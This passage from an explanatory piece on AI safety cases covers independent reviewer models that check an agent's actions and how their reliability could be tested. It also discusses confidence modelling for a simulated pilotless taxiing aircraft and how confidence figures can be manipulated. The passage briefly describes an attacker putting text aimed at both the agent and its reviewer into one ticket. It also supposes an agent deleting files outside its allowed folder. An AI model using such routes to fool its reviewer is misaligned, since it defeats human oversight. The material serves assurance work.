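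In a 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby call for research on AI checkers that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable" than what they monitor. Demonstrating this is difficult. Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't feasibly establish that two systems fail independently, but Bloomfield and Rushby's longer report adds that testing can support modest confidence and reveal signs that independence is absent. The company could collect 300 of the agent's real mistakes and give them to the reviewer. If the reviewer catches all 300, it probably misses fewer than 1% of mistakes like these. But if the agent makes one mistake in 10,000 actions, someone first has to find those 300 among about three million actions. Planting mistakes would take less work, but they may be easier to spot than the agent's own.

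An attacker can make the problem worse by putting text aimed at both models in one ticket. The company can reduce this risk by showing the reviewer only the proposed action and the operator's rules. But then the reviewer can't check whether the action suits the ticket, and the company wanted a reviewer for that check.

### Measuring confidence while a system runs

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) calculates confidence that an aircraft taxiing without a pilot stays within two metres of the runway's centreline. A neural network with over two million parameters estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline from camera images, and a conventional controller steers. All the tests took place in a flight simulator.

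A second, simpler model gives a probability for each possible position. It combines the image, the network's estimates, the aircraft's recent movement and a check for unusual images. In one scenario it gave a probability of about 95% that the aircraft was within two metres. If the probability that the aircraft is further out rises to at least 30%, the system withdraws the claim, and the aircraft can then slow down or stop. Engineers chose 30% by judgement, to balance the danger of leaving the runway against the nuisance of stopping too often.

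The table compares the two ways of detecting that the aircraft had gone beyond two metres. The first network was trained on clear and overcast afternoons, while the second was trained only on clear weather.

| Network and test conditions | Excursions detected by the network | Excursions detected by the confidence model | False alarms from the network | False alarms from the confidence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
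| First network, clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| First network, clear, 10:15 am | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| First network, overcast, 7:30 am | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| Second network, overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |
| Second network, clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |

The network trained in clear weather was almost useless for detecting excursions under cloud, but the confidence model caught nearly all of them. This is encouraging for learned checkers because the confidence model, which applies 280 decision trees to the images, also learned from data. But it uses the same camera as the network and learned from the same kinds of simulated conditions, so the two could still fail together. Asaadi and colleagues describe their validation as "not exhaustive".

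The 95% also has a much narrower meaning than the company's 92.4%. It refers to the aircraft's position at one moment, which the simulator can check, while the 92.4% combines engineers' opinions about an argument. An aircraft that was outside its limit 5% of the time would fall far short of aviation's usual standards. For operator approval, the company has nothing it can measure in the way the simulator measures distance from the centreline.

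Recent work on safety cases for AI is cautious about putting numbers on arguments. The reviewers of DeepMind's case tried weighing its evidence with confirmation theory, which also supplied the ratio used above for the attack team. The exercise helped them examine the evidence from different angles, but they reported that the outputs "were not directly useful". *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. For example, an engineer at the company who lowered the doubt about missed routes from 5% to 1% would raise the total to 96.4% without testing anything. The paper recommends recording the reasons, assumptions and severity for each defeater, especially when somebody dismisses one.

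The company also needs to decide in advance how new evidence will change the case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) distinguishes qualitative defeaters, which either refute a claim or leave it unchanged, from methods that assign confidence a number. If a tester deletes one file outside "scratch", the deletion claim is false, and the agent should stop until engineers close the route. If reviewers reject one of the 30,000 actions they sample, the claim about operator approval may still be true, but the company now needs about 47,000 reviewed actions, with no further rejections, to support it.
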